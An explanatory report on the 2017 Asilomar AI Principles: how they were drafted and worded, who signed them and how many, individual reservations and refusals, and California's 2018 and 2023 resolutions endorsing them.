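# Signatories and institutional uptake of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

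## What the Asilomar AI Principles say and how they were written

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. They cover subjects from research funding and privacy to autonomous weapons and machines that surpass human abilities in general. FLI still collects signatures and has about 5,700 so far. Signing is voluntary, and the significance of a signature depends first on what the principles require and of whom.

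### The conference

FLI held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and followed it with two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. The sequel, Beneficial AI 2017, ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on Sunday 8 January. According to the programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the plenary sessions covered the economics of automation, the prospects for human-level AI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and law, policy and ethics. Participants had at most four scheduled hours to discuss the Principles in small groups, two after lunch on Friday and two on Saturday.

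The caption to the conference photograph and the list of people missing from the photograph together contain a little over 150 names. Later papers give much higher figures. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) gives almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives over 1,000. The list of names does not support these figures, and any percentage of "participants" depends on which count is used.

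Many of those present ran or would later run the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the sponsors, spoke on a panel. Many academic AI researchers attended, as did economists, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. FLI chose the guests. Blue and Hogan object that the public had no chance to shape the agenda or the text, and that leading critics of the industry were absent. They are right about the procedure but partly wrong about the guest list, since one of the absentees they name, Meredith Whittaker, appears in the photograph's caption. Attending the conference did not amount to signing the principles.

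### Drafting and the 90% rule

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the procedure in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Before the meeting, the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a draft set of principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

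At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list, improving some statements, adding several new ones, and in a few cases writing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the attendees about every version of every principle in a final survey. They kept only the statements that at least 90% of the participants supported, which left 23.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the Principles, described them in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) as "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals, including those of Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. Much of their content was already in print by January 2017, so a later code that resembles one of the Principles may have taken the idea from those older reports rather than from the Principles.

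Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) gives a less reverent account of the small groups. The blogger, a guest at the conference, thought most of the draft statements were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch very clever people debate them over lunch. Friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to strong emotion, and the blogger repeats a second-hand, plainly comic report that several tables nearly came to blows. The technology site Gizmodo also described the discussions as often contentious. This may be because people who agree that AI should benefit everybody can still disagree sharply about what they would concede by endorsing a particular sentence.

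A statement needed 90% support in the final survey, so about sixteen objectors among some 150 participants were enough to block it. This rule favoured statements that few participants objected to, whether or not many thought them important. It also worked against precision. If a draft began with everybody's support, and naming a responsible party, setting a deadline and adding a numerical measure each lost 5% of the remaining supporters, the draft would pass with two of these additions, at 90.25%, but fail with all three, at 85.7%. The 5% is invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. Wherever a group had produced competing versions, the looser one had an advantage in the final survey.

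A principle can also meet the threshold when people support it for different reasons or with reservations. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, agreed with Principle 19, that we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. He said scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions about anything. A survey would count his answer as support, but he also said the principle "bothers me" because it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and so to distract from job losses and terrorism. Slate Star Codex similarly observed that the conference as a whole left everyone with an impression of consensus on the value of safety research that was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

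The 90% threshold, however, did not remove the statements on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, which were the ones most likely to embarrass a working AI researcher in 2017. One of the best-received talks at Asilomar was about breaking the taboo on the subject, and included the story of a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret and then learned that the professor was doing the same. Given that taboo, 90% support for a sentence about existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity or its long-term prospects) was new evidence of opinion in the field. That evidence came only from invited guests, but they included researchers who had publicly doubted that superintelligence was worth worrying about.

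### The 23 statements

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, headed "Research Issues", deal with the aims, funding and culture of AI research. Principles 6 to 18, headed "Ethics and Values", cover the widest range of topics: safety, explanations for failures and for automated decisions in court, human values, privacy, the sharing of benefits, human control and weapons. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", concern AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2017.

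Seven of the 23 bear most directly on what signatories and institutions did later.

Under Principle 2, investments in AI should be "accompanied by funding for research" into how to make the technology beneficial. It includes four sample questions, on robust systems, automation and livelihoods, the law, and the values AI should have.

Under Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The principle addresses a familiar problem in the theory of competition. If two teams are equally close to a powerful system and the first to finish gains a great deal, each has a reason to skip safety tests, even if both would prefer that neither did. Cooperation is meant to remove that reason. Lin thought the aim was sound but asked how it could be achieved, given that AI has no licensing, required training or common professional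 identity on which to base a code of conduct.

Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons select and attack people without a human making the decision. The principle addresses only the arms race, so a state or company could build the weapons without contradicting it, as Bartosch and colleagues soon noted.

The remaining four belong to the longer-term group. Under Principle 20, advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Principle 21 requires that risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, so that capability could rise very fast.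 It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to do this. Under Principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity", not of a single country or organisation. The principle does not ban building superintelligence, and it gives no test for when ideals count as widely shared.

### The wording

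Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should". Principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must", with principle 13 prohibiting unreasonable limits on liberty through the use of personal data. Principle 9 uses neither word. It describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, with a responsibility to shape those implications.

The stronger verb "must" in Principle 22 has less force than one might expect, because its subject is a class of AI systems and the principle does not specify who must apply the strict measures. Most of the other principles also have things as their subjects, such as investments, a culture, prosperity or risks. People are the subject of only five: teams in number 5, designers and builders in number 9, people with a right over their data in number 12, humans in general in number 16, and an unspecified "we" in number 19. Two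 of these refer to developers, but only as a class. No principle names a company, a government or any other body that would have to answer for a failure, and none includes a deadline, a measure of success or a penalty.

Several also depend on a qualifying word or phrase. AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". Lin was troubled by the word "commensurate" in Principle 21, and asked whether it referred to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or their product. Lin's example was a catastrophe with odds of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If it would kill eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 deaths, and a modest effort would seem to be enough. If the toll also includes a hundred trillion future people who would never live, it rises to a million. The principle's phrase "expected impact" does suggest multiplication, but a signatory can still get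 either answer, depending on whether future people are counted.

The organisers accepted this openness. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped that the Principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, told Gizmodo that they wanted people to interpret the aim of beneficial intelligence in many ways, so long as developers thought about benefit at all. That is a reasonable aim for a first statement by a field with little habit of making them. But it means that two signatories could act in opposite ways and both claim, without obvious dishonesty, to be following the text.

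The wording of the principles is far from a promise that an outsider could check. A checkable version of Principle 2, for example, might read: "From 1 January 2018, every company that signs will spend at least 10% of its annual AI research budget on safety research, publish an audited figure by 31 March each year, and pay any shortfall into an independent research fund." This version replaces "investments" with the companies that sign, and "accompanied by" with a percentage and a date. An auditor could find out whether a company complied, and failure would cost the company money. Even this version would need to define safety research, since a company could otherwise relabel ordinary work. It would also need a different kind of signatory, because a professor or staff engineer who signs as an individual can sincerely endorse the original sentence but has no authority over a corporate budget.

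FLI has since been more specific. In March 2023, as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* records, it called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This request specified who should act, a threshold and a minimum duration, so anyone with knowledge of a lab's training runs could tell whether it had complied. However, the demand was directed at the labs, and most signatories were not making promises about their own conduct.

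The Asilomar Principles are what lawyers call soft law. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines soft law as instruments that set out substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, unlike hard law such as statutes and regulations. Soft law is attractive because it is faster than regulation, which, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, needs ample time and bureaucratic procedure. The Principles belong at the weaker end of the category, since they have no provision for enforcement and, as Gizmodo pointed out, none for updating.

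Soft law can still matter. Lin argued in 2017 that norms shape behaviour without legal punishment, citing the United States, which had not joined the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines but, Lin said, abided by it to avoid condemnation. This example supports the Principles less than it seems to, because the norm developed around a treaty with a definite prohibition, so everyone could recognise a breach. Soft law that later became hard law is a better example. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, including those on transparency and accountability, to ethics guidelines an EU expert group wrote in 2019.

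An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in February 1975, brought together some 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had stopped some of their own experiments beforehand, and they recommended physical and biological barriers under which the work could resume. Blue and Hogan write that in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Because the biologists had recommended concrete precautions, the agency could make them a condition of funding. FLI published its 23 principles in 2017 without the backing of such an agency, and included a form below them for adding signatures.

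## Who signed, in what numbers, and how signing worked

Anyone with an email address can sign the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute invites readers to "demonstrate your support" by adding their names through a form on its page. The form was still open in April 2026, more than nine years after the conference. People sign the 23 principles as a set and cannot sign only some of them.

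Writers have described signing in stronger and weaker terms. FLI called the signatories "those wishing to associate their name with the list", in a passage quoted by Grebey in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I.* Cuthbertson (2017), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*, wrote that Musk and Hawking were "pledging support", and Bartosch and colleagues called the text a proposal for a voluntary commitment. FLI's phrase is the most modest and fits the form best, since the form is a request for support and contains no promise about what the signer will do.

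### How FLI checks a name

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its explanation of its lists that, before publishing a signature, it confirms the signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data vetting team review the entry. It labels some names "verified", which means it also contacted the person directly, found a public declaration of signing online, or both. An entry without that label could still come from someone using another person's name, if they had a working email address and the entry looked plausible to the reviewer.

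The same explanation accompanies the list for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016). FLI uses this wording generally and may have written it long after opening either list, so it is weak evidence of how strictly anyone checked names in January 2017.

FLI's screening failed at least once, in March 2023. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that, before the press embargo ended, Sam Altman and Bill Gates had appeared at the top of the list of signatories to FLI's letter calling for a pause in AI training. Altman's name was especially surprising because the letter asked OpenAI, among others, to stop training its next models. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them. No similar forgery on the Asilomar list seems to have come to light, though fewer people have had a reason to look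 for one.

The form entry is the only evidence for most of the thousands of signatories, but the best-known ones left other evidence. Musk posted a series of tweets about the Principles on the day they launched, and several researchers gave FLI interviews about the statements they had signed.

FLI's page also gives an address for people who believe their signatures are there by mistake. The page includes no request to renew signatures, so the total is the number of people who have ever signed, less any corrections, not the number who still agree. Stephen Hawking died in March 2018, and FLI still named him as a signatory that August.

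### The count

FLI dates its page 11 August 2017, but Cuthbertson reported that FLI published the Principles on Monday 30 January. GeekWire found more than 800 names on the list that day. The date of that count comes from *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (Boyle, 2017), a short post pointing readers to the GeekWire story. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2017) gave a figure of over 1,500 on 31 January. Some of the first 800 may have signed before launch day, because FLI's own article about the Principles is dated 18 January and participants could have signed before the press heard of them.

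Grebey gave an early breakdown of signatories into AI or robotics researchers and others. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) gives a total for August 2018 but no breakdown. The latest breakdown is in an online encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, whose total matches the counter on FLI's page. Since the total hardly ever falls, the undated counts can be put in chronological order by size.

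| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total | Researchers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2017 | – | – | over 800 | – | GeekWire |
| 31 January 2017 | – | – | over 1,500 | – | CSER |
| Undated | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 | 38% | Grebey |
| Within six weeks | over 1,000 | almost 2,000 | about 3,000 | about a third | Bartosch and colleagues |
| Undated | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% | Future of Life Institute |
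| 31 August 2018 | – | – | over 3,800 | – | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2026 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% | *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* |

About 3,000 of the 5,720 signatures (52%) came in the first six weeks. Bartosch and colleagues date the adoption of the Principles to 6 January, so their six weeks ended in mid-February 2017, or in mid-March if they were counting from the launch. By the end of August 2018 the list had reached two thirds of its present length. The remaining 1,900 or so names arrived at an average of about 21 a month, compared with about 500 a week at the start. FLI's counter stood at 5,720 in both April and May 2026, so either people had practically stopped signing or FLI had stopped updating the number.

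Researchers made up about a third of the list throughout, though their share slowly declined. As the list grew from 3,542 to 5,720 signatories, FLI added 597 researchers and 1,581 others, so researchers were only 27% of the later signatories.

The figure of 3,542 has caused some confusion because it is still on FLI's page, below a counter that shows 5,720. It is the sum of the 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others listed there as having signed "to date". This total falls between the six-week and August 2018 figures, which fits the page's date of August 2017. Most likely somebody at FLI typed the sentence then and nobody has updated it since, while the counter is a separate feature.

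FLI's list divides signatories into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers" but defines neither heading. A doctoral student and the head of a laboratory could both appear under the first. FLI's 2018 announcement was even less precise, naming eleven signatories and then referring to "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". By FLI's own breakdowns, about two thirds of the signatories were not AI researchers, and the form did not require anyone to show expertise.

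The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter has 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the Principles. Its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence had 134,015 by June 2026, about 23 times as many as the Principles. Each of those texts makes one demand that is easy to present to the general public, whereas many of the 23 principles concern the habits and duties of people who build AI.

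### The people on the list

The academic signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also signed.

FLI's announcement names industry signatories Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple. The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code* adds Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook. Guruduth Banavar and Francesca Rossi of IBM signed too, and GeekWire mentions Ho John Lee of Microsoft.

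Most of the headlines were about Hawking and Musk. Other public figures on the list include the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose presence The Irish Times found curious. Patrick Lin, who met Gordon-Levitt at Asilomar, thought an actor could make a real contribution because films shape what people worldwide believe about AI. FLI and others highlight few politicians among the signatories. The encyclopedia article mentions one, Kees Verhoeven of the Netherlands.

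The evidence that Ilya Sutskever signed is stronger than the evidence that Dario Amodei did, and both are important to any judgement of what company leaders did afterwards. The article lists Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, which agrees with FLI's statement that research leaders at OpenAI had endorsed the text. The current version also lists Amodei, who was at OpenAI in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, but a copy from March 2026 does not, so an editor added the name more than nine years after the conference. The editor may have taken it from FLI's list. Amodei did attend the conference, but attendees were free not to sign.

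Sam Altman was also at Asilomar, but neither FLI's announcement nor the encyclopedia article names him. FLI had an obvious motive to mention one of OpenAI's founders if he had signed, so the omission is slight evidence that he did not. It is not conclusive, because both sources name only a selection of signatories.

Blue and Hogan classify the Principles among the "industry-driven" codes of the past decade. The prominence of company researchers and the conference guest list give this some support. The signature counts cannot confirm it, because FLI's category of AI and robotics researchers includes both university staff and company employees.

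### Individuals and their employers

FLI wrote in 2018 that "AI research leaders at" DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the Principles. It did not write that the companies themselves had endorsed them, and there is no sign that any company signed as a body. LeCun, for example, directed AI research at Facebook but did not run the company. A signature like his shows what a senior employee was willing to be publicly associated with, and perhaps that the employer did not object.

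Organisations have signed other FLI texts. Fortune (2018) reported that the XPrize Foundation, which runs prize competitions, signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons alongside Musk and the co-founders of DeepMind. In August 2017, seven months after Asilomar, FLI published a letter to the United Nations on the same subject. The letter was written in the voice of "companies building the technologies" and has 110 signatories. So FLI could get statements on behalf of organisations when it sought them.

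The content of the Principles may explain why no company signed. Principle 12 says people should have the right to "access, manage and control" the data they generate. A Facebook researcher could personally agree with that, but the company would have had to reconcile it with a business built on its users' data, and its lawyers would have had to consider the other 22 principles. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published evidence that a company weighed the Principles in this way and refused to sign.

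Some institutions promoted the text without joining the list. CSER invited its readers to consider signing, and its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, congratulated FLI and said he was delighted that the centre's researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree" the Principles. FLI wrote that the California legislature had "been added to that list" of supporters after its 2018 resolution, although the legislators had voted on the resolution rather than filling in a form.

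Individuals can at least speak for their own work. Ermon told FLI, in a comment on the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, that he did not want his contributions to the field to harm people or help start wars. This is closer to a personal commitment than the principle is, and a professor has the power to keep it. But he said this in an interview, and a person could sign the form without intending anything similar.

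### Agreement with reservations

Dan Weld had a reservation about the priority of Principle 19, on the upper limits of AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as much more worried about job losses, and the need for guaranteed health care, education and basic income, than about Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. Cryptographers plan for the worst case, and Yampolskiy argued that safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as it can, since preparing for this would do no harm if the assumption proved false. Weld would presumably reply that such preparations use up attention and money needed elsewhere. The two men disagree about what the field should work on, which is a large part of what the Principles are for, but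 the total counts each of them as one signatory.

Other signatories wanted different wording. Rossi thought Principle 10, on aligning highly autonomous systems with human values, should also cover systems that advise a human who makes the final decision. In his interview with Conn, Lin objected that Principles 1 and 14, on beneficial intelligence and shared benefit, are implicitly based on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Taken alone, that view could justify severely harming a few people if doing so made the rest sufficiently happier. Lin also doubted that every decision needs human control. He signed because the list consolidated earlier proposals and, at the top level, the statements "seem headed to the right direction".

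The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was honest about this. It published the criticisms on its own site, and its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* told readers to "feel free to disagree" and linked to fifteen interviews. The interviews make those few people's signatures easier to interpret. But fifteen is equivalent to less than 0.3% of the list, FLI chose whom to interview, and nearly everyone else's reasons for signing are unrecorded.

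### A refusal, and the missing denominator

Bill Hibbard, who had written on the safety and ethics of AI, declined to sign and explained why two days after the launch. FLI had invited him to its Puerto Rico conference in 2015 but not to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard (2017) accepted that the text contained many good intentions but objected that it called for transparency in only two situations, when an AI system has caused harm (Principle 7) and when one takes part in a judicial decision (Principle 8).

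Hibbard wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works. He argued that many effects of such systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public will often not know there is a harm to investigate. The other principles make this worse because they are vague. People disagree about values and what a healthy society is, and without disclosure they must trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles fairly. Principle 12, for instance, gives people control over the data they generate but does not mention control over its use, and a service with intimate knowledge of its users can also manipulate them.

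Hibbard anticipated the objection that disclosure would teach malicious people to build dangerous systems. He answered in part that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. He also thought that data mattered more than algorithms, citing a remark by Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. That is less reassuring than Hibbard supposed, since a year's lead could matter a great deal in the kind of race Principle 5 is meant to prevent.

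Hibbard's criticisms were not obviously more serious than Lin's, but the two men differed over what signing meant. Lin took it as approval of a general direction, with the details still to be worked out. Hibbard would not sign because, in his view, signing the Principles "indicates acceptance of this omission". The form allows either reading, so some people who signed will have had the same opinion of the text as some who did not.

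Refusals like Hibbard's are hard to find because most people who decide against signing an open letter leave no record of it. FLI has not published how many people it asked to sign or how many declined, so the response rate can't be calculated. The 1,797 AI and robotics researchers who signed could be most of those who considered the Principles or a small minority. We also can't tell how many signatories read all 23 statements. Only about 150 people attended the conference, so even if every one of them signed, at least 97% of all signatories had no vote on the final wording.

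## California's 2018 resolution and its 2023 repeat

In August 2018 the California Legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles as a set. The resolution is a statement of opinion. The Future of Life Institute announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the principles, which many readers would take to mean a law.

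### What a concurrent resolution does

To make a law in California, both houses of the Legislature pass a bill and send it to the governor. A resolution doesn't go to the governor and has no force of law; it expresses the Legislature's will or opinion, according to Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses and, according to the California Secretary of State's *Action Codes*, takes effect only after it is filed with that office.

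Legislators use concurrent resolutions mostly for internal business, such as their joint rules, and also for observances. A 2019 resolution, for example, recognised a week in May as Infrastructure Week. California Globe counts 229 Assembly concurrent resolutions in the 2023–24 session.

ACR 215, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), has two operative clauses. In the first, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and "related public policy". The second tells the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author, but does not require sending them to any agency or company. The resolution did not legally require companies to follow the Principles, and the Legislature remained free to pass bills that contradicted them.

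Most of the Principles concern the people who build or use AI, but the words "related public policy" in ACR 215 also cover the legislators' own work. This gave anyone drafting or criticising a later AI bill a reason to compare it with the Principles, so the best test of the resolution is whether anyone made that comparison.

### From introduction to filing

Kevin Kiley, a Republican and vice chair of the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, introduced the resolution on 5 April 2018. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) and Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), which uses data from the Legislature's website, list the same steps after that. CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) also gives the length of each recorded discussion.

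| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces ACR 215 | – | – |
| 19 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
| 25 June | Assembly adopts it | no count given | 6 minutes |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| 30 August | Senate adopts it | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
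| 7 September | Filing as Resolution Chapter 206 | – | – |

The Assembly probably adopted the resolution by voice vote, which would explain the missing count. Committee staff later confirmed that nobody in either house voted no.

The four discussions lasted 62 minutes in total, half of that time in Senate Judiciary. Half an hour is a long time for a text that then passed 5–0, which suggests that some senators had questions. However, CalMatters' listing does not name the witnesses or questioners, and the length of a recording does not show how tough the questioning was.

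ACR 215 had 73 sponsors, of whom 51 were Democrats and 22 were Republicans. LegiScan counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent because it uses party labels from after 2018. Brian Maienschein later became a Democrat and Chad Mayes an independent, but both were Republicans at the time of the vote. All 73 sponsors sat in the 80-seat Assembly. They included all ten members listed in the *2017–18 Legislative Summary* of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which first approved the text. The number of sponsors may overstate the strength of this bipartisan support, because the Assembly revised the list of co-authors on 25 June, the day of its own vote, and an unknown number may have joined when the resolution was already certain to pass.

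### The signatures as an argument

ACR 215 has six recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for adopting a resolution. The first three describe what AI can do, which industries it may disrupt and how much good it could bring if developers make it secure, reliable and consistent with human values. The next two recount the Asilomar conference and reproduce the Principles. The last states that, as of March 2018, "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers" had endorsed the Principles, along with leaders in government, industry and academia.

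None of the recitals defends a particular principle. For example, the drafters did not explain why the state should favour race avoidance or how legislators might promote it. They based their case for choosing these principles over others on who had written and signed them.

Kiley argued the same way. He described the text as the work of leading AI researchers and added, "The heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories," Nick-Kearney reported in *Kiley*, an article for the government technology site Techwire. Kiley also mentioned Musk and Hawking. Those people had signed as individuals, but a legislator with no background in the subject could easily have concluded that the companies endorsed the text.

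The recital about signatories also inflates the list. FLI described the 1,200 as AI and robotics researchers but did not call them leading. The recital presents FLI's remaining category, "Other Endorsers", as the leaders in government, industry and academia. The figure of 1,200 matches the one on FLI's page by August 2017, so March 2018 is probably when the drafter read the page rather than when the signatures were counted.

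Kiley had a second purpose, which did not depend on the quality of the Principles. He expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area" and thought the Legislature had considered it only in narrow ways. The Principles call for exchange between researchers and policymakers, and Kiley told Nick-Kearney that the resolution was a way to begin that dialogue and put the issues "on people's radar". A resolution without legal force could achieve this modest aim.

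After the Senate vote, supporters gave different reasons for welcoming it. Kiley said the endorsement would help "to reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's work on AI policy, wanted new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". ACR 215 did not require anyone to choose between these aims. A state can pursue both up to a point, but they conflict when the safest course is to let a competitor finish first.

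FLI then presented California's vote as a historic step and urged other governments to support the Principles. The signatures had helped persuade the Legislature, and FLI could now use the Legislature's support to persuade others, although legislators had added no new evidence about the merits of the Principles.

### ACR 96

Josh Hoover, a Republican Assembly member, introduced ACR 96 on 12 June 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a common subject of political debate. The staff analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), calls the measure "virtually identical" to ACR 215. Staff acknowledged that the six years since the conference were "several lifetimes" in technology, but judged that the Principles were as relevant as ever.

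The main change was in the recital about signatures. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) reproduces the new version, which lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 leaders in other fields. The total of 5,720 is still on FLI's counter in 2026, so all the signatures counted after August 2018 had arrived by June 2023, at about 33 a month. FLI has most likely stopped updating the number, since tens of thousands of people have signed its other statements since June 2023 and it is unlikely that none of them also signed the Principles.

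Committee staff were sometimes careless with the text. They wrote that the Principles had the endorsement of "world leaders in government, industry, and academia", which again overstates the standing of those FLI lists as "Other Endorsers". They also described the Principles as placing people's wellbeing above corporate profits, though none of the 23 mentions profits. They wrote that the measure did not specifically address the existential threat described in a recent public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, even though Principle 21, which they reprinted in full, explicitly covers existential risks.

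The committee approved ACR 96 by 10–0 on 11 July and sent it to the consent calendar, a list of uncontested measures that a house can pass together without debate. LegiScan's *Votes* (2023) lists the Assembly vote of 14 August as 74–0, with six members absent, and 52 Democrats and 18 Republicans as sponsors. No organisation, including FLI, had registered support or opposition by the time of the committee's analysis.

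The last recorded action on ACR 96 was the Senate's referral to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August 2023. AGORA, a policy database, wrongly lists the measure as "Enacted 2024-11-30" in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), again using the Legislature's own data, shows no Senate vote, no filing with the Secretary of State and no version of the text later than the one Hoover introduced. A concurrent resolution cannot take effect until the second house adopts it and it is filed, and CalMatters marks ACR 96 as failed. AGORA's date is the day the two-year session ended, so a person or a program probably mistook the end of the session for enactment.

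The record contains no reason for the failure. Probably no senator cared enough to put the measure on an agenda in the session's remaining year. Opposition is unlikely, since nobody had voted against it. The 2018 endorsement had no expiry date, so letting the repeat lapse made no practical difference.

### The Blueprint resolution

The Legislature did complete another AI resolution that month. Senator Bill Dodd's Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17) backed the White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint has five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or access to services: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Unlike the Asilomar Principles, it mentions algorithmic discrimination but not superintelligence or autonomous weapons.

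Open States' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that the Assembly adopted both SCR 17 and ACR 96 on 14 August. SCR 17 reached the Secretary of State on 23 August, the same day the Senate sent ACR 96 to the committee it never left.

SCR 17 has stronger wording than ACR 215. The adopted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), commits the Legislature to "examining and implementing these principles in its legislation and policies". No court could enforce that commitment, but it identifies who should act. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Dodd's office gave ChatGPT the White House's summary of the Blueprint and asked it to draft the resolution. The Senate adopted the resolution 33–0, and Local News Matters' *California legislature adopts AI drafted resolution on regulating leveraging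 AI use* (2023) mentioned the drafting method in its headline. The only registered supporter was the Santa Monica Democratic Club.

The staff analysis of SCR 17 was far more thorough than the analysis of ACR 96 written two weeks later, which made SCR 17 better suited to educating legislators, if a resolution can do that. The SCR 17 analysis went through the Blueprint's principles one by one with actual cases, such as a hospital whose software confused a patient's medication history with that of her dog, and noted where California law already covered the point. It also named a pending bill, AB 331 on automated decisions, that would draw on the Blueprint. The ACR 96 analysis reprinted the 23 statements but discussed none of them individually.

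### Later use of ACR 215

Rudy Salas, a Democrat who had co-sponsored ACR 215, made the most serious attempt to build on it the following spring. His bill, AB 594, proposed a chief AI officer and an eight-member advisory commission on AI, whose duties included proposing an ethical framework "informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles". The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB594* (2019) sets out all 23 as a legal definition. If the bill had passed in that form, the Principles would have entered California's Government Code, though only to inform advice that the state could ignore.

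In *Artificial intelligence* (2019), staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited ACR 215 in the bill's favour, observing that such a framework was "consistent with prior public policies supported by this Legislature". Guiding values are supposed to be used this way, with staff checking a member's proposed bill against what the Legislature has already endorsed.

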